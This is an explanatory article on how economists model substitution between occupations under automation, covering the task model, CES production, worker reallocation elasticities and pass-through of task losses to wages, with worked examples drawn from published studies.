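# Elasticities of Substitution Between Occupations in Models of Automation: Uniform, Nested and Distance-Based

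## What does an elasticity of substitution decide in a model of automation?

When machines or software take over part of the work in one occupation, wages and jobs usually change in other occupations too. Workers whose occupation shrinks look for jobs elsewhere, and employers buy more of any kind of work that has become cheaper. In a model of automation, elasticities of substitution determine the size of both responses.

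An elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the relative quantity of two things falls when their relative price rises by one percent. If the elasticity between clerks and sales assistants is 2, and clerks' pay rises by 1 percent relative to sales assistants' pay, employers cut the ratio of clerks to sales assistants by 2 percent. If the elasticity is zero, employers keep the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost. The two are nearly interchangeable when the elasticity is very high, so a small difference in pay shifts almost all hiring to the lower-paid occupation.

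Economists disagree about how the elasticity of substitution should vary across pairs of occupations. The simplest models use a single elasticity for every pair. Others group occupations and make substitution easier within a group than between groups. Some recent models make substitution harder the more two occupations differ in the skills they use. All of these models describe production in much the same way.

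### Tasks, occupations and exposure

That account is the task model, which Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) illustrate with a smartphone in *Tasks at work*. Producing the phone involves designing it, making the chip, battery and screen, assembling them, checking the quality, managing the inventory and getting the product to a shop. The producer gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Within one narrow task, workers and machines are perfect substitutes. In *Automation*, Restrepo (2023) gives the example of a welding robot that does the same job on car parts as a human welder. This is a simplification, since welders use tools and robots need operators, but Acemoglu and colleagues argue that little changes so long as the tools and operators are a small part of the cost.

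In this model, automation means that capital becomes able to do a task that only labor could do before. Suppose a unit of some clerical task costs $20 when a clerk does it. Software that does it for $25 has no effect, but software that does it for $15 replaces the clerk (the displacement effect) and makes the final product cheaper (the productivity effect). The two effects need not be proportional. Software that does the task for $19 displaces the clerk as completely as software that does it for $1, but it saves only $1 per unit. Economists call this "so-so" automation, and it is the kind most likely to leave workers worse off.

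Pay and employment statistics are grouped by occupation, so the model has to link tasks to occupations. Restrepo treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, does the same and puts every task in exactly one occupation. Let α be the share of all tasks that an occupation's workers perform. If machines take over a fifth of their tasks, α falls by 20 percent. This fall is the labor demand shock, written d ln α, where "d ln" means a small proportional change. A technology that creates new tasks for the occupation raises α.

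The shock differs from exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology *could* perform. To measure exposure, Fan had ChatGPT judge 19,200 task descriptions from 862 American occupations on whether conventional machines and software could do each task without human intervention, and whether generative AI could. Textile machine operators scored 51 percent for conventional automation and 2 percent for AI, while economists scored 31 and 86 percent. The 86 percent is the share of economists' tasks that AI could feasibly do, not a forecast of the share they will lose. A shock follows only where employers find the machine cheaper and adopt it.

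### The CES formula

To get from tasks to wages, the model needs a rule for how different kinds of work combine into output. The usual choice is the CES formula, short for constant elasticity of substitution. In Fan's version, with L for the number of workers in an occupation, y for total output and A for general productivity, it reads:

y = A · [ Σ α^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The sum runs over all occupations. The formula looks forbidding, but what it implies for hiring is simple. For any two occupations, 1 and 2, with wages w₁ and w₂, employers choose

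L₁ / L₂ = (α₁ / α₂) · (w₁ / w₂)^(−σ)

Relative employment thus depends on how many tasks each occupation still has and how much each occupation costs. The exponent σ is the elasticity of substitution, and it is the same for every pair of occupations, so a welder and a machinist are exactly as substitutable for an employer as a welder and a nurse. If σ = 1, an occupation's share of the wage bill stays the same when its pay changes, and if σ is above 1, that share rises when its pay falls.

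Automation enters this formula through the weights α. In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) contrast this task model with the older one that Katz and Murphy (1992) made standard, in which technology makes skilled workers more productive at everything they do. In the older model, that productivity gain raises skilled workers' relative pay only if the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers is above 1, so the elasticity determines the direction of the effect as well as its size. Katz and Murphy estimate the elasticity at about 1.4, which means that a 10 percent gain in skilled workers' relative productivity raises their relative pay by only about 3 percent. The model can therefore explain the rise in the American college premium only with very large productivity gains. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that skilled workers' productivity would have had to grow by 11.3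 percent a year between 1963 and 1987. Overall productivity would then have grown by at least 1.9 percent a year, but it actually grew by 1.2 percent.

When technology works by moving tasks, this difficulty goes away. If a group of workers loses tasks, its relative pay falls whatever the elasticity is. The elasticity determines only how far it falls.

### Four elasticities under one name

So far "the elasticity" has meant the response of employers choosing between occupations. Economists use the same phrase, and often the same Greek letter, for at least three other responses. Much of the apparent disagreement about the elasticity's size comes from this shared terminology.

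The elasticity between tasks, λ, measures how strongly producers shift from one task's output to another's when their relative price changes. Acemoglu and colleagues assume it lies between 0 and 1, which makes tasks complements. For example, a phone needs both a battery and a screen, so manufacturers don't leave out the screen when batteries get cheaper.

The demand elasticity between occupations, σ, describes the same kind of choice, but between the work of whole occupations. Fan uses 1.34, taken from Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023). In Fan's model λ and σ are the same number, because output combines tasks directly and every task that an occupation's workers perform costs that occupation's wage. Shifting between occupations is therefore the same as shifting between tasks. This keeps the model small, but a value of 1.34 makes tasks substitutes, which is hard to reconcile with the view that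 they are complements.

The machine–worker elasticity, m, describes how easily machines replace workers inside one occupation. It matters most in models where technology makes existing machines better and no task changes hands outright. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, build such a model and show that two forces then pull against each other. Better machines lead employers in the occupation to use fewer workers per unit of output, to a degree that m governs. They also make the occupation's output cheaper, so that customers buy more of it, to a degree that σ governs. In a simplified version, with one group of workers and equal mobility between all occupations, the relative wage changes by

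(m − σ) / (m + θ − 1)

times the change in the occupation's relative cost, where θ is the mobility of workers. If m is larger than σ, cheaper production lowers the wage. If σ is larger, the wage rises, and if they are equal, relative wages do not move at all. With Carpena and Galle's illustrative values (m = 1.95, σ = 1.34, θ = 2.9), a 10 percent fall in relative cost lowers the relative wage by about 1.6 percent. Here, unlike in the case of lost tasks, elasticities do decide who gains and who loses.

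The reallocation elasticity, θ, describes how strongly workers move between occupations when relative wages change. Both Fan and Carpena and Galle derive it from differences in individual talent. θ is high if most people would be about as good at another job as at their own, because a small pay gap then moves many of them, and low if most people are much better at one job than at any other. If workers were perfectly mobile, no wage gap between occupations could last, however unequal the shock, because everybody would leave the worse-paid one. If workers couldn't move at all, the whole shock would fall on the occupation's wage.

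| Symbol | Who responds | What they choose between | Symbol in the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Producers | One task's output or another's | λ in Acemoglu and colleagues, σ in Fan |
| σ | Producers | One occupation's work or another's | σ in Fan, ψ in Carpena and Galle |
| m | Producers, inside one occupation | Machines or workers | σ in Carpena and Galle |
| θ | Workers | Jobs in one occupation or another | θ in Fan, κ in Carpena and Galle |

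"Elasticity of substitution" can also refer to the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo derive from the task model and show is at least as large as λ. When skilled labor becomes cheaper, producers make more use of skill-intensive tasks, which is the response λ measures, but they also give skilled workers some tasks that others did before. Elasticities estimated from broad data on wages and employment normally include both responses, so they don't isolate λ.

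### From lost tasks to lower wages

We can derive the effect of automation on one occupation from σ and θ in two lines of algebra. We compare an occupation that loses tasks with one that does not, and measure each change below relative to the unaffected occupation. For now, we assume that every pair of occupations is equally close.

Employers: d ln L = d ln α − σ · d ln w

Workers: d ln L = θ · d ln w

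The employers' equation is the CES hiring rule in terms of changes. The workers' equation is the definition of θ. Employment can only take one value, so the two right-hand sides must be equal, and solving for the wage gives

d ln w = d ln α / (σ + θ)

d ln L = θ · d ln α / (σ + θ)

The two elasticities add up because a wage cut both makes employers want more workers and makes some workers leave. Suppose that α falls by 20 percent, σ is 1.34 and θ is 3.12. At the old wage, employers want 20 percent fewer workers than the occupation has. For each 1 percent cut in the wage, employers want 1.34 percent more workers and 3.12 percent of the workers leave, so the gap shrinks by 4.46 percentage points. Closing it takes a wage cut of about 4.5 percent, by which point employment has fallen by 14 percent.

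If θ is 1.10, fewer workers leave at any given wage, so the wage falls further, by 8.2 percent, and employment falls by 9 percent.

| Relative change after a 20% fall in α, with σ = 1.34 | Nobody moves (θ = 0) | θ = 1.10 | θ = 3.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −14.9% | −8.2% | −4.5% |
| Employment | 0 | −9.0% | −14.0% |
| Pass-through | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

(These figures treat 20 percent as a change of 0.20 in logarithms. A literal loss of one task in five is 0.223 in logarithms, which would make each wage and employment figure about 12 percent larger.)

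Both values of θ are Fan's estimates from American data for 1980 to 2000. The 3.12 comes from a model with one elasticity for all pairs of occupations, and the 1.10 from a model with skill distance, in which it governs only moves across a skill boundary. The column for 1.10 therefore fits an extreme case, in which a shock hits every occupation with the same skill equally and workers have no similar occupation to escape to. Most occupations draw on several skills, so few workers are this exposed. Still, the choice of structure matters, because lowering θ from 3.12 to 1.10 nearly doubles the wage loss with the same technology and the same employers.

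The last row of the table needs some explanation. Pass-through is the share of the shock that ends up in wages, and the obvious way to compute it would be to divide the fall in the wage by the fall in α. That would mix two units, since α measures how many workers employers want and w measures what they pay. The natural yardstick is the wage change that would occur if nobody moved. With employment fixed, the wage has to fall until employers are willing to keep everybody, which means a fall of d ln α / σ, or 14.9 percent in the example. Dividing the actual wage change by this amount gives

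pass-through = σ / (σ + θ)

which always lies between 0 and 1. The remainder, θ / (σ + θ), is the part that employment absorbs. Dividing by d ln α itself would give 1 / (σ + θ), and with immobile workers and a σ of 0.5 that "share" would be 2.

The size of a published shock depends on the unit it is measured in. Fan writes that a 30 percent demand shock lowers wages by 9 percent in a model with uniform elasticities. That 30 percent is already in wage units and corresponds to a task loss of about 40 percent.

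A higher σ raises pass-through but makes the wage loss smaller. If σ were 3 instead of 1.34, with θ at 3.12, pass-through would rise from 0.30 to 0.49, while the wage would fall by 3.3 percent instead of 4.5. Employers who respond strongly to wages need only a small pay cut to keep their workers, so the shock is smaller when measured in wage units. Pass-through is therefore a good measure for comparing occupations or models with the same σ, but a poor one when σ differs.

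### Relative and absolute effects

Everything in the table is relative to an occupation that lost no tasks. To show whether a worker's pay goes up or down, the model also needs the change in output. Automation that lowers costs raises output, which raises the demand for every kind of work. In Fan's equations, this adds the same term, d ln y / σ, to the wage change of every occupation, so it cancels in any comparison between two occupations.

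The elasticity of substitution, θ, can determine whether an occupation's wage rises or falls after automation. In the earlier example, an occupation loses 20 percent of its tasks. If it is small enough that its displaced workers hardly affect pay elsewhere, its workers break even when total output rises by about 6 percent (4.5 percent times 1.34) with θ at 3.12, or about 11 percent with θ at 1.10. Automating a single small occupation is unlikely to raise output that much, but a wave of automation across the whole economy might.

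The size of the gains from automation depends on how much it cuts costs in each automated task. Software that does a task for $15 saves more than software that does it for $19. Acemoglu and colleagues show that average wages rise in proportion to these savings if markets are competitive, returns to scale are constant and capital is available at a steady price. So automation raises the average wage in their model, though perhaps by very little, and it can still lower the real pay of the workers it displaces. Economists rarely observe the savings directly. For industrial robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo use a figure of 30 percent per task.

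Relative effects are easier to estimate because they do not require this information. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 demographic groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that when a group lost 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12 percent relative to others, and its hours worked per person by 8.2 percent. (The wage effect is larger than in the example above partly because people can leave an occupation but not their demographic group.) The regression's constant absorbs whatever raised or lowered all 500 groups' wages together, including productivity gains. The estimate would therefore be the same if the affected group's wage fell by 12 percent and the others' did not change, or if it fell by 2 percent and the others' rose by 10 percent.

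Comparisons between firms have a similar limit. Restrepo reports that firms that automate often hire more people than their competitors do. This is partly because lower costs let them take customers from those competitors, so we can't infer from the finding whether total employment rises or falls.

Displacement also pushes down the wage in the comparison occupation, because some of the workers who leave the automated occupation take jobs there. Economists call this a ripple effect. The wage gap between the two occupations therefore understates the harm that displacement does to the workers it hits, not counting any gain from higher output.

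## What does a single elasticity for all occupations assume about workers?

Displaced workers push wages down more in some occupations than in others only if they find some moves easier than others. Models with a single reallocation elasticity assume that all moves are equally easy. They derive θ from economist Andrew Roy's 1951 idea that people differ in what they are good at, and each person takes the job in which their abilities earn the most.

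### From individual talent to employment shares

Suppose every worker has a separate productivity in each occupation. One worker's might be 1.4 as a bookkeeper, 0.9 as an accountant and 2.1 as a welder. Each occupation pays its own wage w per unit of productivity, so this worker would earn w times their productivity in each job, and they take the one that pays the most.

Nobody observes these scores, so economists assume a distribution for them. The usual choice is the Fréchet distribution, which has a long right tail: most people are middling at any given job and a few are extremely good. The share of people whose productivity in an occupation lies below a level x is

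exp(−A · x^(−θ))

Here A reflects how productive people are in that occupation on average, and is different from the general productivity A in the production formula. θ describes how much individuals differ. For two occupations with the same A, the share of people who are at least twice as productive in one as in the other is 2 / (1 + 2^θ), which is 21 percent if θ is 3.12 and 64 percent if θ is 1.10.

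The uniform model also assumes that a person's scores are independent of each other, so a talent for bookkeeping reveals nothing about a talent for accounting. This makes the employment shares easy to work out:

1. A worker's potential pay in an occupation is w times the score. The chance that it lies below some amount u is exp(−A · w^θ · u^(−θ)).
2. Because the scores are independent, the chance that potential pay lies below u in every occupation is the product of these terms, exp(−Φ · u^(−θ)), where Φ is the sum of A · w^θ over all occupations.
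3. A worker chooses bookkeeping if it pays some amount u and every other occupation pays less. Adding up the probability of this over all values of u gives bookkeeping's share of employment, π:

π = A · w^θ / Φ

Dividing one occupation's share by another's cancels Φ and leaves (A₁ / A₂) · (w₁ / w₂)^θ. Expressed in changes, this ratio is the workers' equation from the previous section.

### Bookkeepers, accountants and welders

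The share formula also determines where people go when they leave an occupation. If the wage in occupation 2 rises by 1 percent, employment in occupation 1 falls by θ · π₂ percent. For a given θ, this response depends only on the size of occupation 2, not on what occupation 1 is or how much the two jobs have in common.

With a single elasticity for all occupations, the ratio of employment in any two occupations depends only on those two, so a change in a third occupation's pay doesn't affect it. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

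Suppose that bookkeepers, accountants and welders each make up 1 percent of workers, that θ is 3.12, and that bookkeepers' pay falls by 1 percent. About 3.1 percent of bookkeepers leave, and every other occupation grows by about 0.03 percent. Of every thousand who leave, about ten become accountants and about ten become welders. If there were twice as many welders as accountants, twice as many of them would become welders as accountants.

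This is hard to believe, and it follows from assuming that workers' scores are independent across occupations. A bookkeeper about to leave moves to their second-best occupation, and with independent scores that is as likely to be welding as any other occupation of the same size. If good bookkeepers also tended to be good accountants, accounting would be the second-best choice for many more of them. Distance-based models rely on correlations of this kind.

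The assumption also gets less plausible as the list of occupations gets longer. With nine broad occupations, a modeler can at least argue that all of them are far apart. But suppose a statistical office splits bookkeepers into payroll and ledger bookkeepers. If pay then falls only for payroll bookkeepers, the model moves them into ledger work no more readily than into an equally large group of welding jobs.

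### The same pass-through everywhere

With many occupations, each of the two equations from the previous section needs one addition. Employers hire more workers in every occupation when output y rises, and workers compare their occupation's wage with the employment-weighted average wage W.

Employers: d ln L = d ln α − σ · d ln w + d ln y

Workers: d ln L = θ · (d ln w − d ln W)

Setting the two equal and solving for the wage gives

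d ln w = d ln α / (σ + θ) + (d ln y + θ · d ln W) / (σ + θ)

The first term contains the occupation's own loss of tasks. Changes in other occupations enter through the second term, which is the same for every occupation. Shocks elsewhere can therefore raise or lower all wages together, but they cannot change the wage gap between two occupations that are not directly affected.

The table below compares two cases in which bookkeepers lose 20 percent of their tasks. In one, only bookkeepers lose tasks. In the other, all office workers, including bookkeepers and accountants, lose 20 percent of their tasks, and this group makes up 20 percent of all workers. Both cases use σ = 1.34 and θ = 3.12 and hold total output fixed, which leaves out any gain from higher productivity.

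| Wage change | Only bookkeepers lose tasks | All office workers lose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | −4.6% | −6.6% |
| Accountants | −0.1% | −6.6% |
| Welders | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| Gap between bookkeepers and welders | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

With a single elasticity, accounting is no better an alternative for bookkeepers than any other occupation of its size. When accounting shrinks along with the rest of office work, its decline only adds to the number of people looking for work everywhere, which hurts welders as much as bookkeepers. Pass-through, measured against the average wage, is σ / (σ + θ), or 0.30, for every occupation in both cases.

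### When newcomers are less productive

So far, L has been the number of people, which is correct in the main version of Fan's model, where talent reduces the effort a job takes but does not raise output. Talent raises output instead in the models of Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, and Carpena and Galle. A person with a score of 2 then does as much work as two people with a score of 1, so employers care about effective labor, the number of workers times their average score.

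If the wage for bookkeeping rises by 1 percent, about θ percent more people choose it. These newcomers had better options at the old wage, so on average they are less suited to bookkeeping than the people already there. With Fréchet scores, the average score in the occupation falls by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its wage relative to the average. Effective labor therefore rises by only θ − 1 percent, which explains the −1 in Carpena and Galle's wage formula. In this version θ has to be greater than 1. As θ approaches 1, the supply of effective labor to each occupation becomes fixed, even though people still move.

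The correction makes wages respond more. Pass-through becomes σ / (σ + θ − 1), and with θ still at 3.12 it rises from 0.30 to 0.39. When an occupation loses 20 percent of its tasks, its wage per unit of effective labor now falls by 5.8 percent relative to other occupations, instead of 4.5 percent.

If the average score falls by exactly as much as the wage per unit rises, average pay per person is the same in every occupation, as Caunedo and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, average pay differs between occupations only because some employ more graduates, older workers or men. The model overstates pay in low-skill services by 40 percent and understates managers' pay by 18 percent, but comes close for most other occupations.

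Selection also matters in real data, but less than independent Fréchet scores imply. Fan used a long-running American household survey to estimate how much wages had fallen by 2019 in an occupation whose tasks are all exposed to automation, relative to one with no exposure. Comparing average pay across occupations gave a fall of about 26 percent, or 0.30 in the logarithms Fan uses. Following the same people within the same job gave about 45 percent, or 0.60. Fan attributes the difference to less productive workers leaving, which raised the average among those who stayed. Selection thus hid about half of the fall in logarithms. With independent Fréchet scores, it would have hidden the entire fall for workers of the same age, gender and education.

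### Why economists kept the assumption

Among the 306 occupations in Fan's list, there are more than 93,000 possible responses of employment in one occupation to the wage in another. No dataset is large enough to estimate them all separately. The uniform model replaces them with one number, which a regression of employment changes on wage changes can approximate.

The uniform model also needs very little data to answer a "what if" question. If ŵ is the ratio of an occupation's new wage to its old one, its new employment share is

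new π = π · ŵ^θ / (sum of π · ŵ^θ over all occupations)

The unobserved productivities A have dropped out because the old shares already reflect them. Suppose an occupation employs 2 percent of workers and its wage falls by 10 percent while other wages stay the same. With θ at 3.12, its share falls to 1.45 percent. A researcher can do this calculation for every occupation in the census with a table of employment shares and a spreadsheet.

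Fan proves that a version of this shortcut also works when scores are correlated, which makes the shortcut a weaker argument for the uniform model than when it seemed to require independent scores. Observed employment shares are still enough, although the formula is longer and researchers must estimate a few more parameters.

### Two applications: computers and equipment

Burstein and colleagues used the uniform model to study why the pay of educated American workers rose relative to others' between 1984 and 2003. They divided workers into 30 groups by age, gender and education, and jobs into 30 occupations, and measured how many people in each group and occupation used a computer at work. Each worker in their model has an independent score for every combination of occupation and equipment type, and chooses the two together. They estimated both θ and σ at 1.81, which is a coincidence.

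The skill premium, the pay gap between more and less educated workers, rose by about 15 percent over the period. The growing supply of educated workers alone would have lowered it by about 11 percent. Burstein and colleagues attribute roughly 60 percent of the upward pressure on the premium to computers, and roughly 80 percent to computers and shifts in demand between occupations together.

These results depend a good deal on θ. In Burstein and colleagues' sensitivity tests, computers contribute 0.229 (in logarithms) when θ is 1.26 and 0.121 when θ is 2.36, the two ends of its 95 percent confidence interval. Those contributions are about 81 percent and 49 percent of the upward forces. When θ is higher, a smaller wage difference is enough to explain the moves people made, so computers account for less of the change in pay and unexplained productivity accounts for more.

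Caunedo and colleagues studied all equipment and software, not just computers, in 24 categories that include aircraft and medical instruments. They used official job descriptions for 1977 and 2015 to identify the tools each occupation used, and combined these with data on investment and prices to estimate the machine–worker elasticity m separately for nine broad occupations. It averages 0.81 in high-skill occupations and 1.5 in the others, so cheaper equipment tends to replace machine operators and office staff more easily than managers or professionals.

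Caunedo and colleagues then estimated how cheaper and better equipment changed the American labor market between 1984 and 2015. The share of workers in each of the nine occupations changed by 3.0 percentage points on average, up or down, and equipment alone would have produced a change of 2.9 points. Equipment accounts for 72 percent of the shift toward high-skill occupations and about half of the rise in the college premium. When they gave every occupation the same m, the average change that equipment produced fell to 0.5 points. This is strong evidence that differences in m between occupations matter. But the model has a single θ for workers, so it can't show whether differences on the workers' side matter as much.

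The two papers treat workers in the same way but reach some different results. Caunedo and colleagues find that computers and software contributed 22 percent of the rise in the college premium, while Burstein and colleagues attribute 60 percent to computers. Burstein and colleagues also find that computers narrowed the pay gap between men and women, whereas Caunedo and colleagues find that equipment as a whole widened it by 17.5 percentage points. The gap widened because equipment raised pay most in managerial, mechanical and transport jobs, where women in the model are relatively less productive. The results differ because the papers model machines differently, cover different equipment and study different years.

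Both papers relax the assumption by dividing workers into groups, 30 in one paper and 12 in the other. Independence of irrelevant alternatives then holds within each group but not for the workforce as a whole. For example, most young men without a degree work in manual jobs and few work in accounting, so when welders in this group lose work, most of them move to other manual jobs. But the groups capture only differences that follow age, gender and schooling. Among women in their forties with a degree, bookkeeping is still no closer to accounting than to any other occupation of the same size.

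The papers' values of θ also differ widely. The table below puts each value into the simple pass-through formula with the same σ. It leaves out the machines in the last three models, so it compares only the values of θ and doesn't reproduce the papers' results.

| Source of θ | What talent does | θ | Response of effective labor | Pass-through if σ = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan, single elasticity | Makes work easier | 3.12 | 3.12 | 0.30 |
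| Fan, with the selection correction | Raises output | 3.12 | 2.12 | 0.39 |
| Carpena and Galle, illustrative value | Raises output | 2.90 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| Burstein and colleagues | Raises output | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Caunedo and colleagues | Raises output | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Economists who agree on a uniform elasticity can still disagree about whether a third or four fifths of a shock ends up in wages, perhaps partly because they use different evidence. Fan estimated θ from how employment changed over two decades in which automation lowered some wages. Caunedo and colleagues inferred it from how much pay varies among people with similar characteristics in the same occupation. Their method may understate mobility, because pay also varies with luck, reporting errors and general ability, none of which makes it harder to change occupation. Yet when Burstein and colleagues tried an estimate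 from the spread of wages, they got 2.62, which is higher than their main estimate.

The estimate of θ may also depend on how many occupations a study uses. If scores were independent, θ would be the same for nine broad occupations as for 306 narrow ones. But if people mostly move between similar jobs, many of their moves stay inside one broad occupation, and a study with nine occupations will find less mobility. The lowest value in the table comes from the study with the fewest occupations, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the number of occupations is the reason.

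### When one elasticity is a fair average

A uniform elasticity can still give roughly correct answers if a shock is scattered across unlike occupations. Suppose bookkeepers can easily become accountants but not welders, and welders can easily become machinists but not bookkeepers. If bookkeepers and welders lose tasks while accountants and machinists do not, both groups can easily move to an unaffected occupation. A single θ that averages over easy and hard moves may then predict fairly well how many people leave and how far wages fall, even though it mispredicts where they go. If bookkeepers and accountants lose tasks together, the same θ overstates how easily they can move to other occupations.

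This defense holds better for some shocks than for others. Fan broke several shocks to the American labor market into components and used a model with skill distance to calculate how strongly workers would respond to each component. A substantial part of the shocks from an aging population fell on components with elasticities above 2.5, fairly close to the uniform estimate of 3.12. The largest component of the shock from Chinese imports, about a third of the total, had an elasticity of 2.1. Fan contrasts both with automation and AI, whose largest components had elasticities between 1.8 and 2.0. The contrast is clear for aging but small for Chinese imports, where a uniform elasticity of 3.12 would also overstate workers' mobility.

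## How does the way work is combined in production change the result?

In the models so far, automation removes tasks from an occupation, and a single number, σ, describes how employers respond. But much of the equipment that firms buy is a cheaper or better version of a machine that the occupation already uses, such as a more precise lathe for a machinist or faster drawing software for an architect. This can raise or lower pay in the occupation, because employers need fewer workers for each unit of output but sell more units.

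### When machines get cheaper

Carpena and Galle's wage formula from the first section combines these two responses with the movement of workers. P is an occupation's unit cost, Q its output and L its effective labor. Each change below is relative to another occupation.

Labor per unit of output: d ln L − d ln Q = −m · (d ln w − d ln P)

Customers: d ln Q = −σ · d ln P

Workers: d ln L = (θ − 1) · d ln w

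Adding the first two lines gives employers' total demand for labor, (m − σ) · d ln P − m · d ln w. Setting this equal to the third line and solving for the wage gives

d ln w = (m − σ) / (m + θ − 1) · d ln P

Suppose better machines lower an occupation's unit cost by 10 percent, with σ at 1.34 and θ at 3.12. Employers then sell 13.4 percent more units, whether m is 1 or 2. If m is 2, they need 20 percent less labor per unit, so at the old wage they want 6.6 percent less labor in total, and the relative wage falls by about 1.6 percent. If m is 1, they need only 10 percent less labor per unit, so at the old wage they want 3.4 percent more labor in total, and the relative wage rises by about 1.1 percent.

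Worker mobility can change the size of the effect but not its sign. With θ at 1.10, the same cost reduction lowers the wage by 3.1 percent if m is 2 and raises it by 3.1 percent if m is 1.

The formula starts from a fall in unit cost, and machines must improve by a much larger percentage to produce that fall. Carpena and Galle put labor's share of an occupation's costs at 76 percent. If m is 2, machines that become 10 percent more productive lower unit cost by about 2.7 percent and the relative wage by only 0.4 percent. Carpena and Galle also prove that an occupation whose machines improve more than another's always becomes relatively cheaper, even after wages adjust, so comparing m with σ also shows whether better machines raise or lower its relative wage.

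Labor's share of an occupation's costs is a poor guide to who gains, because it depends on whether m is above 1, while the relative wage depends on whether m is above σ. If m is 1.2 and σ is 1.34, a 10 percent fall in unit cost raises the relative wage by 0.4 percent while labor's share of costs falls by about 2 percent. The higher wage causes part of that fall by making machines more attractive to employers.

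In one of Carpena and Galle's simulations, better machines lower real wages, not just relative wages, which some economists have doubted is possible. When machines become 10 percent more productive in an occupation with a tenth of all workers, the real wage there falls if m is at least 2. If the occupation has a third of all workers instead, its real wage falls only when m is high and the improvement is small, because a larger share of the economy benefits from the lower costs.

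### Cheaper machines and lost tasks

In the basic model, losing tasks always lowers an occupation's relative wage, while cheaper machines can raise it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore treat better capital and the automation of new tasks as separate kinds of technical change. The two can overlap, however. Carpena and Galle point out that their equations also follow from a model in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task. In that model, m measures how many tasks move from workers to machines when machines get slightly cheaper. A high m means that workers and machines are close competitors in many of the occupation's tasks.

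What separates the two cases is the size of the cost saving relative to the number of tasks lost. Carpena and Galle's model also allows a shock that removes labor directly. If b is the weight of labor in the occupation's production, their equations imply

d ln w = [d ln b + (m − σ) · d ln P] / (m + θ − 1)

Suppose b falls by 20 percent, with m at 1 and the other values as before. If the new machines cost as much as the workers they replace, unit cost stays the same and the relative wage falls by 6.4 percent. If unit cost also falls by 10 percent, customers buy more and the relative wage falls by only 5.3 percent. Unit cost would have to fall by about 45 percent to leave the relative wage unchanged. If m is above σ, cost savings make the relative wage fall further, because employers respond by using still more machines.

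### How much σ matters on its own

Even when the wage is certain to fall, σ affects how much it falls. The table uses the earlier example of an occupation that loses 20 percent of its tasks, in the basic model without m.

| σ | Wage change, θ = 3.12 | Wage change, θ = 1.10 | Pass-through, θ = 3.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.5% | −12.5% | 0.14 |
| 1.34 | −4.5% | −8.2% | 0.30 |
| 3 | −3.3% | −4.9% | 0.49 |

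A sixfold increase in σ, the elasticity of substitution between occupations, reduces the wage loss by about two fifths if workers are mobile. The reduction is about three fifths if they are not, because employers then have to do more of the adjusting. An error in σ therefore matters most for the least mobile workers.

Pass-through is more sensitive still, even if a researcher observes the changes in wages and employment perfectly. Fan calculates it as

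pass-through = d ln w / (d ln w + d ln L / σ)

If an occupation's relative wage has fallen by 10 percent and its employment by 20 percent, the pass-through is 0.20 when σ is 0.5, 0.40 when σ is 1.34, and 0.60 when σ is 3. Fan took σ from earlier work, so the level of every pass-through figure in that paper depends on the borrowed value. Comparisons between occupations are safer, since changing σ moves all the figures in the same direction.

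### What the published estimates measure

Estimating m is difficult because prices and technology change together. If employers in an occupation buy more machines per worker as machines get cheaper, they may be responding to the price. Or the machines may have become more useful in that occupation, so that employers would have bought more even at the old price. Caunedo and colleagues separate the two by assuming that usefulness changes at a steady rate. They then use changes in relative prices caused by the supply of workers. They predict this supply from birth rates 16 years earlier and each occupation's mix of graduates and non-graduates. Birth rates are weak predictors of labor supply in low-skill services and in mechanics and transport, so for those occupations the researchers use export booms, which draw workers into other jobs.

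The table shows their estimates for 1984 to 2015. The last two columns show what Carpena and Galle's formula gives for these estimates when θ is 3.12 and relative unit cost falls by 10 percent.

| Occupation | m | Relative wage, σ = 1.34 | Relative wage, σ = 1.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 0.65 | +2.5% | +4.2% |
| Mechanics and transport | 0.73 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| Professionals | 0.86 | +1.6% | +3.2% |
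| Managers | 0.93 | +1.3% | +2.9% |
| Low-skill services | 1.32 | +0.1% | +1.4% |
| Sales | 1.38 | −0.1% | +1.2% |
| Machine operators | 1.41 | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Precision production | 2.06 | −1.7% | −0.6% |
| Administrative services | 2.18 | −2.0% | −0.9% |

Caunedo and colleagues estimate m at 0.88 for the economy as a whole. A model with that single value would predict that cheaper equipment raises relative pay in every occupation that uses it, including office administration.

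The estimates also vary with the type of machine. Carpena and Galle cite Eden and Gaggl (2018), who find an m of 2.14 between information technology and routine workers, rising to 3.27 over their sample, and about 1.43 for non-routine workers. For industrial robots in Japan, Adachi (2025) finds values from about 1 in abstract work to 2.71 in production. Carpena and Galle know of no direct estimates for large language models. They assume a range from 0.9 to 3 and place each occupation within that range according to how often people hand its tasks to the chatbot Claude instead of working on them with Claude.

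This gives technicians an m of 2.51 for language models, compared with 0.65 for equipment in general. A 10 percent fall in cost raises technicians' relative wage by 2.5 percent if m is 0.65 and lowers it by 2.5 percent if m is 2.51. Estimates from past equipment may therefore give the wrong direction for AI's effect on relative wages, though the 2.51 is assumed, not measured.

The table uses two similar values of σ, one from Caunedo and colleagues and one from Burstein and colleagues. Switching from one to the other turns a small loss for sales workers and machine operators into a gain.

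Like θ, σ may depend on how finely a study divides occupations. An employer can probably substitute a ledger bookkeeper's work for a payroll bookkeeper's more easily than production work for office work. If so, σ should be higher for a finer list, and the 1.34 from nine broad groups would be too low for Fan's 306 occupations.

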